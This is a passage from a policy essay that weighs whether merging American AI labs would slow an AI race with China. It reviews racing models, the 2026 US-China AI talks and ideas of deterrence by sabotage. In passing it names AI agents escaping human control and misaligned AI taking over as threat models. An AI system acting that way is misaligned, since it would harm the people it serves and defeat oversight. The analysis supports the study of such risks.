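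This is poor evidence that fear of China drives the labs. A company that wanted lighter rules for profit would make the same argument, because it works on politicians of both parties. Arbel and Tokson call the race a possible "convenient alibi" for labs that neglect safety. Meta's record does not fit Zuckerberg's words very well, since DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Some executives may sincerely fear a Chinese lead. A company would give better evidence of that fear if it accepted costly rules because they hurt China more than they hurt the company.

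Warnings about China can intensify the race even if nobody in the industry believes them. If they persuade Congress to reject a common rule, American labs remain free to race one another. Fear of China then helps preserve a race in which China isn't the main competitor. This makes it hard to say how much of today's pressure is domestic and how much is foreign, and it suggests that rivalry with China makes the domestic race more intense.

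### Is there a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson think politicians have misdescribed the contest. A race has a finish line, as the race to the Moon did, but they see no point at which one country will have won at AI. Weapons have spread to other countries with the means to build them, and Arbel and Tokson expect AI to spread faster. A country could win a lasting military victory only by using a temporary advantage to conquer or permanently disable the other side, which they consider a very different project from the one voters are hearing about.

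Arbel and Tokson also argue that speeding up helps the follower. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept o1's methods to itself, but competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked and was worth copying. Leaders in some industries, notably stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, have stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson reply that those leads depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill, while AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and departing staff.

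The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI might soon improve itself, so that a small advantage would grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because returns on research usually diminish and because chips and electricity would become bottlenecks. They say competitors would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves, unless self-improvement alone produced exponential gains.

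Even if they are right about all of this, there could still be pressure to race. The American labs have no finish line either, and they still hurry to keep up with one another. A government might value a temporary advantage far more than a company would. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defense that made a rival's nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could defeat the available countermeasures, but leaders would have to trust that he is right while their rival moved ahead.

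When knowledge leaks, a lead is less valuable because others soon have the same abilities, but the leader also has less time for caution. How leaks affect racing depends on whether decision-makers care more about reaching an ability first or about keeping it to themselves.

The skeptics' more troubling argument is that a false belief in a race can start a real one. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each government invests to protect itself and the other sees the investment as a threat. China's real intentions in 2026 could then matter less than American guesses about them. If Washington acts as if Beijing is racing, Beijing may eventually start racing, and American officials would take this as proof that they were right all along.

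### The dialogue of 2026

The two governments have at least started to talk about AI. Officials discussed it at trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Xi and Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue during Xi's visit to Washington later that month. Under the terms reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the two sides would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing said it "respects the US side's wording" but kept its own, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

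Bessent said the talks might cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The two countries want much the same thing on these subjects. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would help only if developers on both sides took the time to use them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, the two countries will cooperate more on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American labs needed to keep their lead.

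None of the announced outcomes limits how fast either country develops AI. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

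Chan also thinks that Trump could approve the talks because he was confident that America was ahead. If so, the pressure from China depends on how secure American leaders feel, and it may not dominate under every arrangement of the labs. A merger could make those leaders feel more or less secure, depending partly on how Beijing responded.

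## Why would fewer labs race less?

Researchers have built several mathematical models of developers that trade safety for speed. In most of them, developers race less when there are fewer of them, which is the formal case for a merger. But the reasons differ between models. In one model, the most dangerous number of competitors can be two, which is about how many a merger would leave if China stayed in the race.

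### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early, simple model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of skill between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

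A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1.

A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, the risk of disaster with n teams is

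1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is smaller than en. Above that level, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. More teams mean more risk because a cut in safety hurts a team only if it wins, which happens less often in a crowded field, while the cut improves its chances by as much as ever. With µ and e both equal to 1, the formula gives a risk of 75% for four teams and 50% for two.

The number of teams and the enmity between them enter this formula only as a product, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 carry the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. A merger that halved the number of teams would not reduce the risk if the remaining two disliked losing to each other twice as much. American labs can tolerate one another's successes, at least commercially, but two governments might well find each other's successes intolerable.

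More information generally raises the risk. If every team knows every other team's skill, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little when the lead is narrow. With the same values of µ and e, the risk rises to 80% for four teams and 67% for two. Today's labs are fairly close to this case, because anyone can compare their released models. Merging still helps here, because the gap between the best team and the next best is wider on average when there are fewer teams.

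The exception is when each team knows its own skill but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors than against one, so having more teams is safer if skill matters enough. With an enmity of 0.5, going from four teams to two cuts the risk from 36% to 19% when µ is 2, but raises it from 3.1% to 4.7% when µ is 4. This is a weak argument against merging because the reversal happens where the danger is already small. Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging groups to merge, to reduce both their number and the enmity between them.

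The model leaves out most of what happens during a real race. In it, the teams choose once, the first AI ends the contest, and nobody can slow down after seeing a worrying test result. The model explains why a crowded field would skimp on safety, but we can't use it to estimate how many months of delay a merger would produce.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth it

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety directly lowers a team's score. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom but leaves less for speed, so the firm takes longer to reach AGI and is less likely to get there first.

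In this model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Splitting the industry into more firms leads each one to spend a larger share of its budget on speed and a smaller share on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Merging firms moves resources back towards safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, even after allowing for the risk of doom. With more firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains, in an account of the paper by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so if others are racing, it may as well try to win. The school suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending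 billions on development.

The critical size matters for a merger because merging labs also pools their resources. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It can also lower the risk of doom when there are few firms, because they can put more into safety as well as capability, but it raises the risk when the number of firms is above the critical size. Dziuda therefore favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

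That reasonably describes a merged project with a generous budget, but it would work only if the whole field were small enough, and the field presumably includes foreign developers. Nobody knows the critical size for the real industry. The assumption of a fixed pool is also doubtful for a merger, because a government that combined the labs to beat China would probably give them more chips and money. The project could then spend a smaller share of its resources on speed than the labs do now and still move faster.

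Reducing the number of firms can make the race safer in this model, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can also do so in some circumstances. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage its private competitors to be more careful. Such a project would add a competitor, so safety depends on the developers' goals as well as their number. A merged project that aimed to win would not have the same effect.

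### Two rivals may be the worst number

Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion about races with few competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, he agrees that a single developer would be safer than several, but finds that two competitors can be more reckless than three or four. One of his examples is the race between two governments to build the atomic bomb in 1942, when physicists on both sides worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction that destroyed the world.

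Each developer in his model decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps the developer compete, but a catastrophe follows if anyone loosens them past an unknown limit. The least careful developer therefore sets the risk for everybody. A developer that is stricter than the least careful one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all of them choose the same level of restriction. The developer that most wants to win determines how loose that level can be.

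A race between two developers is dangerous because a small advantage is then most likely to decide the winner. Among N equal developers, making one's technology slightly more powerful improves its chances in proportion to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. But a larger field also adds to the danger in another way, because each developer expects to win less and so has less to lose from a catastrophe.

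Polborn says that two competitors are the worst case when the prize is fairly small compared with the catastrophe. His equilibrium condition implies that two developers are more reckless than four if the gain from winning is less than twice the loss from a catastrophe, with both measured against surviving but losing. Most people would consider human extinction bad enough to meet this condition easily. A government that regarded defeat as nearly as bad as extinction would not meet it, because its loss from a catastrophe would be small by this measure. With such a government in the race, two competitors would be less reckless than four.

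The two papers differ mainly in what an extra competitor changes. In the 2026 paper, an extra competitor leads developers to spend less of a fixed budget on safety. In Polborn's earlier model, the only downside of restrictions is lost competitive strength, and an extra competitor makes any small advantage less decisive. Both effects seem plausible for AI, and neither paper measures which is larger. In both papers, one developer is safer than two, but merging the American labs would not produce a single developer while China had its own.

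Polborn's result about the least careful developer is also a problem for supporters of a merger. If that developer is outside the merged project, the careful developers would still have to match it or accept a lower chance of winning, even after combining.

### When rivals wait for each other

Competition can also delay a product's release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two firms that each choose whether to deploy an AI system now or later. The system may be unsafe, and the firm would pay for only part of the harm. The firm that deploys first gets a larger market share, and its deployment shows everyone whether its system is safe. The two systems are similar, so a fault in one suggests a fault in the other. A firm that waits can run its own tests, which may be unreliable.

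If two firms' systems are nearly identical and private tests are poor, each firm has a reason to let the other deploy first, because it can learn a lot from the result without taking any risk itself. Both may therefore wait, even when they would earn more in total by deploying immediately. A merged firm would have no rival to wait for, so in this case the merger would bring deployment forward.

Whether firms rush or wait depends largely on how dangerous they think the technology is. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given advantage from going first, competition leads to premature deployment when the probability of an unsafe system is fairly low. When the probability is higher, the firms wait for each other too long. When it is higher still, neither deploys early, whether they compete or cooperate. A merger would slow deployment only in the range where competing firms rush.

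Sometimes the firms could settle on either caution or haste, depending on what each expects of the other. Choi and colleagues call the hasty outcome a race driven by "fear of missing out". It can happen when a firm learns more from its own tests than from watching its rival, because the rival's entry then makes early deployment more attractive. Merging the firms would help, but so might convincing each that the other would wait.

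A single firm does not automatically deploy at the right time either. Choi and colleagues show that its incentives match society's only when the harm to others, divided by the firm's own liability, equals the benefit to consumers, divided by the firm's profit. If the harm to others is larger than that, the firm deploys too early even with no competitors. A merged project immune from lawsuits could have a severe form of this problem.

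These results apply best to failures that a company can correct. In the model, a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system, but that may be impossible if an AI has escaped human control. Anthropic and OpenAI also show little sign of waiting for each other's experiments, since they released their February models on the same day.

### How much safety must a month's delay buy?

If racing pressure is best judged by the delay a developer would accept, Gan's (2026) model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is useful. It calculates how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a racing lab will accept it.

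The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5% and customers get the rest. More capability research ends the period sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make powerful models safe.

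Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not happened already. Hazard adds up over time, so a rate of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12%, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of equal labs | 1 to 4 |
| r | Discount rate, the loss in value when a payoff comes one month later | 0.25% a month |
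| κ | Contest sensitivity, or how strongly arrival dates decide who wins | 7.5% a month |
| Π | Prize for commercial leadership, which one lab wins | 3B |
| B | Value that each lab has without the prize | Any positive amount |
| π | Prize as a share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.75 for one lab, 0.6 for two, 0.5 for three, 0.43 for four |

With κ at 7.5%, each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. Being early therefore helps a lot but does not guarantee a win, as we would expect in a market where customers can switch to a later model.

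Suppose one of N equal labs considers arriving a month later. If every lab delayed by a month, the industry's cumulative hazard would fall by some amount V. One lab's delay cuts it by V/N, because the model assigns each lab an equal share of the total hazard. The lab that waits counts only its own benefit from this cut and ignores the benefit to the other labs, an effect called the hazard externality.

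The lab has two costs to set against V/N. It loses r because its payoff comes a month later. It also loses part of its chance at the prize. An equal lab wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay reduces that by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying by the prize, Π, and dividing by what the lab can expect to receive, Π/N + B, gives a loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying everything by N gives Gan's condition:

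V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the threshold. A lab with a high threshold refuses delays that would make everyone much safer. For a single lab, the contest term disappears and the threshold is r. It is also r for several labs under a common rule that makes them all wait together, since none of them falls behind. In this model, merging all the competitors has no advantage over a rule that binds them all.

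| Labs | Threshold for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Removing the last rival reduces the risk most, by 47 percentage points. Going from four labs to two cuts it by 28 points, and going from four to three cuts it by only 6. A merger that left two competitors would therefore reduce the risk much less than the comparison between one lab and several suggests.

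Even the result for one lab depends on its willingness to wait for years. Spending 0.06% of compute on capability research is close to stopping, and it is hard to imagine a government project choosing this while its predecessors' customers, investors and generals waited. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months. Takeoff then lasts 30 months and the risk is 47%, not far below the 53% for two labs that race. A single lab with the same deadline would face the same risk, so much of the benefit of having no rivals disappears if somebody else sets a date.

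### The inputs are illustrative

Gan takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and describes them as a scenario, so the figures here are not forecasts. Gan also chose the value of κ so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, and did not derive it from market data. The contest for the prize accounts for whatever speed the other terms cannot, so its large role is partly a result of how the model was set up.

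Another assumption in the model is that safety knowledge grows with time. Each additional month removes about 8% of the danger still ahead, but it also means another month of living with risky systems. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability scale, which labs at full speed cover in about the last three months, so time spent learning before then is valuable. If safety research taught nobody anything, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a single lab would have no reason to slow down. Merging therefore has less benefit if researchers can't make much progress before the dangerous systems exist.

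The results are weaker when the starting risk is lower. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the chance forecasters gave that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. The threshold for three labs then falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. A common rule reduces the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a drop of 21 points, compared with 69 in the more dangerous case.

The contest for the prize also explains less of the gap between racing and a common rule in the safer case. Removing the contest while leaving the hazard externality in place closes 69% of the gap in that case and 91% in the more dangerous one. These shares depend on which force is removed first, because the two reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap in the safer case and 65% in the more dangerous one. Gan's method breaks down at still lower risks. No value of κ produces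 the assumed racing speed if the full-speed risk is below about 12% or if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

### Three American labs and a foreign rival

Gan's formula is for domestic labs, and he models rivalry between two countries separately. But we can use it to see what a merger might do when a foreign competitor remains. We did the arithmetic in this example ourselves.

Suppose three American labs compete with one foreign lab of equal strength. With four rivals, each lab has a threshold of 10.6%. If the three American labs merge, two rivals remain and the threshold falls to 5.0%. Before the merger, every lab would have rejected a month's delay that cut the hazard by 7%, but the merged project would accept it. This is the simplest argument for merging, and it does not require China to slow down first.

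That result assumes that the new contest is no more sensitive to arrival dates than the old one. If that sensitivity, κ, increases by a factor of about 2.25, from 7.5% to about 16.9% a month, the threshold for two rivals returns to 10.6%, and the merger will have removed two rivals without making anybody more willing to wait. A year's head start would then give the leader an 88% chance of winning the prize, up from 71% at the original sensitivity.

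Government involvement and secrecy could each make the contest more sensitive. A government that believes a lead of months could decide a war will care more about arriving first than a company that can recover from coming second does. If the merged project stopped publishing and kept its staff from changing employers, less of its knowledge would reach its rival, so a lead would last longer and arriving first would be worth more.

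A larger prize alone could not bring the threshold for two rivals back to 10.6%. Even if the winner took everything, the threshold would be 8.0% with the sensitivity, κ, at its original value. But with a prize that large, κ would have to rise by a factor of only about 1.35 for the threshold to reach 10.6%. A rivalry in which each side fears for its survival could plausibly raise both the prize and κ.

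In the safer scenario, the gain from a merger is harder to cancel. The 25% calibration implies a κ of about 1% a month, which gives thresholds of roughly 2.3% for four rivals and 1.1% for two. The contest would have to become about three times as sensitive to cancel the gain. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous should therefore expect a merger to bring a smaller but more robust benefit.

The example treats the foreign lab as an equal, although Chinese developers are probably months behind. This lag matters little with the original κ. If the foreign lab would arrive four months later, the American threshold still falls from about 10.8% before the merger to 4.5% after it. A lead matters more when the contest depends heavily on timing, because the leader is already likely to win. With κ at 2.25 times its original value and the same four-month lead, the merged project's threshold would be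 about 8.1% and its rival's 11.8%, so more of the pressure would fall on the follower.

We have also left out the merged project's larger supply of chips, competitors outside the two projects, and disagreements within them. We assume each project counts only the damage to its own stake. A government might also care about its citizens' lives, which would make it more willing to wait than a company, or it might care mostly about military advantage.

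The most important omission concerns where the danger comes from. Gan's main formula holds the industry's total hazard constant at a given speed, so each lab contributes a smaller share when there are more labs. He also considers the case in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. The number of labs then has much less effect on the pressure each one faces. In that version, the threshold is about 8.0% for four rivals and 7.5% for two, and a 7% rise in κ would cancel the difference. A merger could still lower the total risk, since two projects have fewer chances to cause a catastrophe than four, but both would be in almost as much of a hurry as before.

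## Would a merged American project make China race harder?

Merging the American labs would end the competition among them, but in Gan's model, stronger competition with China could cancel the benefit. How strong that competition becomes depends partly on how Beijing reacts.

A merger could set off the security dilemma that Arbel and Tokson describe, in which one state's defensive step looks like a threat to another, and both can end up less safe even if neither wanted a fight. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) credit the idea to the political scientist Robert Jervis and note that the dilemma is worst when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. They often do in AI, where a model that finds flaws in software can help repair a power grid or shut one down. If Washington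 moved the labs' staff and chips to a guarded site purely to keep spies out, the move would look to Beijing much like the start of a weapons program.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that advocates of racing overlook this effect. Racing may make sense if the other side is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and point out that each country's choice influences the other's.

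### Four possible responses

China could respond by trying to go faster, and Forethought guesses that it would. Money is probably not the main obstacle. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, without an American merger to prompt it. Chips are scarcer, so China may already be moving about as fast as its hardware allows. If so, until Chinese factories could make more chips, an order to hurry would mostly change how the existing ones are used, for example by moving them from serving customers to training runs.

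This is a good reply to the claim that China would speed up, but a weaker one to the claim that it would race harder, because a developer that can't get more chips can still test its models less or refuse a delay it would once have accepted.

Beijing could also merge its own labs. Forethought warns that the American lead might then stay the same, or even shrink if China centralized faster and more efficiently. China would have a particular reason to merge them, because its companies split a limited supply of advanced chips and could pool them for a training run that none could manage alone. But a merger would end the domestic competition that has probably helped keep these companies near the frontier, and there is no public sign that Beijing plans one. If it happened, the race would be between two state projects. In Polborn's model, rivals are most reckless when there are two of them and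 a catastrophe is much worse than losing.

The effect on theft is harder to judge. A single project would probably have better security than today's labs, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought expects Chinese spies to try harder and perhaps earlier, before the defenses are ready, and can't say which effect would be larger. Today's defenses appear weak. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that spying on most AI companies takes only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. If Chinese intelligence already takes whatever it wants, a merger can't increase its efforts by much and might reduce what it gets. But strict security could put off the researchers the project needs, because they would be under constant surveillance.

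The fourth response is to slow the Americans down by sabotage or coercion. Forethought gives the example of blockading Taiwan, whose factories make most of the advanced chips that American labs use. Export controls already keep the best of those chips from Chinese labs, so a blockade would hurt American developers more. But it would also risk a war, and China would lose a lot of trade, so Beijing is unlikely to respond to a merger this way. A blockade becomes more plausible if Beijing concludes that it is about to lose the race permanently.

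The precedents for sabotaging a rival's program are mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it never did. The Stuxnet computer worm, however, did damage Iran's nuclear enrichment program. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a war game about AI rivalry in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though players in a game don't face the consequences of a real war.

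### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman take the beliefs that would justify an American race to superintelligence and ask what follows if China shares them. They don't defend the beliefs themselves. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent.
2. Governments understand this, act rationally, and put their own survival first.
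3. The United States therefore can't let China get there first, and should race.
4. By the same reasoning, China can't let the United States get there first, and must see an American project as a threat to its survival.
5. China will therefore try to steal the project's work or stop the project before it finishes.

If China can steal the project's research, it keeps pace and the race achieves little. Better security makes theft less likely but an attack more likely, because China has more reason to attack if it can't steal the research. A single secure site is also easier to destroy than several.

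Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack an American project, and reject them all. China might not have realized how much superintelligence matters, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its data centers, power use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thinks it can win the race, but that requires a close race, in which the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

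Their other two dangers would come from the project succeeding. A system could give a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. And whoever controlled it would have as much of an advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese, which could threaten the democracy the project is meant to protect.

They conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above about 11 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50 percent.

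The argument is strongest against people who want a race because they expect total victory. It is weaker against those who want a merger for better security or a general technological edge. Katzke and Futerman say that pursuing such an edge need not become a race to superintelligence. Experts also disagree about step 1. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly give more actors destructive tools.

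The argument also doesn't depend on a merger. If superintelligence is decisive, Beijing should fear it just as much from OpenAI, since Washington could take over the company. China has not attacked the American labs' data centers, so its leaders probably don't yet have much confidence in both beliefs from steps 1 and 2, or don't think the danger is close. The main effect of a merger could be to change their minds, because a government that takes over its leading technology companies has plainly decided that the technology is important enough to justify doing so.

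### Would sabotage deter a merged project?

Hendrycks and colleagues start from a similar premise and propose a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. The methods escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data, then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missiles. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists and could postpone superintelligence.

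They single out an American Manhattan Project as a bid that would invite such attacks. Satellites could easily watch a compound in the desert, and many of the project's best researchers would be Chinese nationals. If they are right, a merger might mainly slow the American project while China continued at much the same speed. That would shorten the American lead and could increase the pressure on the merged project.

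The theory holds only if China can see how far the project has got, tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary commercial one, and do lasting damage. Washington must also believe that China would go through with it despite the risk of war. Whether China could do lasting damage is uncertain, because a lab can often restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that nobody can defend a data center above ground from hypersonic missiles, and that building underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

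Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds the idea useful but says the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. An American president who shared this view would not be deterred. Chinese leaders might still try smaller acts of sabotage, which could make both sides more hostile without stopping anything.

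The effect of deterrence on racing would also depend on how the merged project responded. It might hide its progress and hurry to finish before an attack, which is the worst outcome for safety, or it might accept inspection to show that it was not seeking dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues favor inspections, remote data centers and a shared understanding of how a conflict could escalate. A merger could help a little, since one project may be easier to inspect than five companies.

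### What RAND's models assume

Abraham and colleagues reduce the rivalry to two identical countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still has a chance x of arriving first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the added risk of catastrophe. A country facing a careful rival gains from accelerating when

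(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what the country gains from its better chance of winning. If this is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off being careful. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which it is stable for both to be careful or for both to accelerate.

Some invented numbers show how merging could move the countries from one game to the other. Let A be 100, B be 20, x be 0.3 and c be 25. Accelerating alone then brings a gain of 16, less than its cost, so mutual caution can last. If pooled national projects are so effective that a country that stays careful has only a 10 percent chance of winning, the gain rises to 32 and caution is no longer stable. Secrecy has a smaller effect in this example. If it leaves the loser less to copy, so that B falls to 10,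 the gain rises from 16 to 18.

In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This is because the games assume that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, so the second improves its own chances without adding to the risk. On that assumption, a merger that Beijing sees as a decision to race will make China race. But if a second reckless project adds enough danger, China might do better to stay careful. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among their model's limitations.

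In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Caution is easier to sustain the more it earns before AGI arrives and the further off AGI seems. To sustain caution in the example with a gain of 32 and a cost of 25, a careful country must earn about 0.8 more per round than one that accelerates alone if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round. At 50 percent, it must earn 7 more. If a merger convinced Beijing that Washington expected AGI soon, it would make caution harder to sustain even if nothing else changed.

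*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, is gloomier. In its basic game, countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. New "wonder weapons", the chance to strike first and even repeated play all make matters worse. Only adding shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that escapes control, creates some room for cooperation.

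Roussel and colleagues' model allows one country to be ahead, which fits the present situation better. When the two are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. When one has a lead, it may pause while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A merger that lengthened the American lead could produce this second pattern, reducing the pressure to race in the United States but not in China. Confidence that superintelligence is possible also encourages racing in the model, and a merger would probably make Beijing more confident of that.

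None of these models uses data on Chinese intentions. In all of them, fear of a shared catastrophe makes restraint more likely, and each government's beliefs about the other matter as much as the truth.

### Would Beijing see a difference?

A merger can't alarm Beijing much if Beijing already regards the American labs as part of the American state. Patell and Guest (2026) offer some evidence that it does in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They quote a 2025 dissertation by W. Xiao on how Chinese military researchers discussed AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. The researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power and treated private firms as an extension of the state.

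This probably makes a merger less of a shock than its critics assume. But researchers who write for an army have an interest in describing foreign threats, and they don't set national policy. Believing that Washington could use Google's technology is also different from watching it take over Google's lab. Patell and Guest use the evidence only to show that American policy towards China matters even while companies build the AI.

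A Chinese leader considering a preventive attack has to believe that AI could give a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that Washington would use it to destroy China's independence. Creating doubt about any of these beliefs might prevent an attack, so it matters whether the United States can persuade China that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its survival. A merger would tend to strengthen the belief that the United States is on course. Its effect on beliefs about American intentions depends more on how Washington presents the merger.

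A project that Congress funded for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, in the Commission's words, would give Beijing reason to expect the worst. Some people in the industry have already given it similar reasons. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which calls for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". If the project were announced with inspections and limits on military use, and Beijing believed the announcement, it would have less reason for alarm.

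The hard part is getting China to believe an American promise not to dominate it. A government can make a promise without giving anything up, and Patell and Guest show that making a large sacrifice to signal good intentions may not help either. A government that planned to dominate China would gain even more from avoiding a preventive war than a government with peaceful aims would, so it would willingly make the same sacrifice. A penalty that applies only if the promise is broken works better, such as the forfeiture of valuable American assets. Even then, the United States might gain more from breaking the promise than it would lose by forfeiting any assets it could put up.

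American intentions can also change after an election, or once overwhelming power is within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, China attacks if the chance of such a change exceeds the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from being dominated. If domination would be five times as bad as war, China attacks when the chance is above 20 percent. However, the model assumes that the United States is certain to get a decisive advantage, and real leaders would be much less sure.

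American officials could also prepare for a dangerous period without trying to win it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend making the country more resilient and better able to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI development takes. This defensive work would still worry Beijing somewhat, but less than a bid for superintelligence would, and it doesn't require a merger.

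### Moscow and the Manhattan Project

The closest historical test is the Soviet reaction to the American atomic bomb. Soviet intelligence knew by the autumn of 1941 that British scientists considered a uranium bomb feasible. In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, took the secrecy as a further clue, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet program. Stalin's government restarted uranium research that September and put Igor Kurchatov in charge of a new laboratory in 1943. By June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

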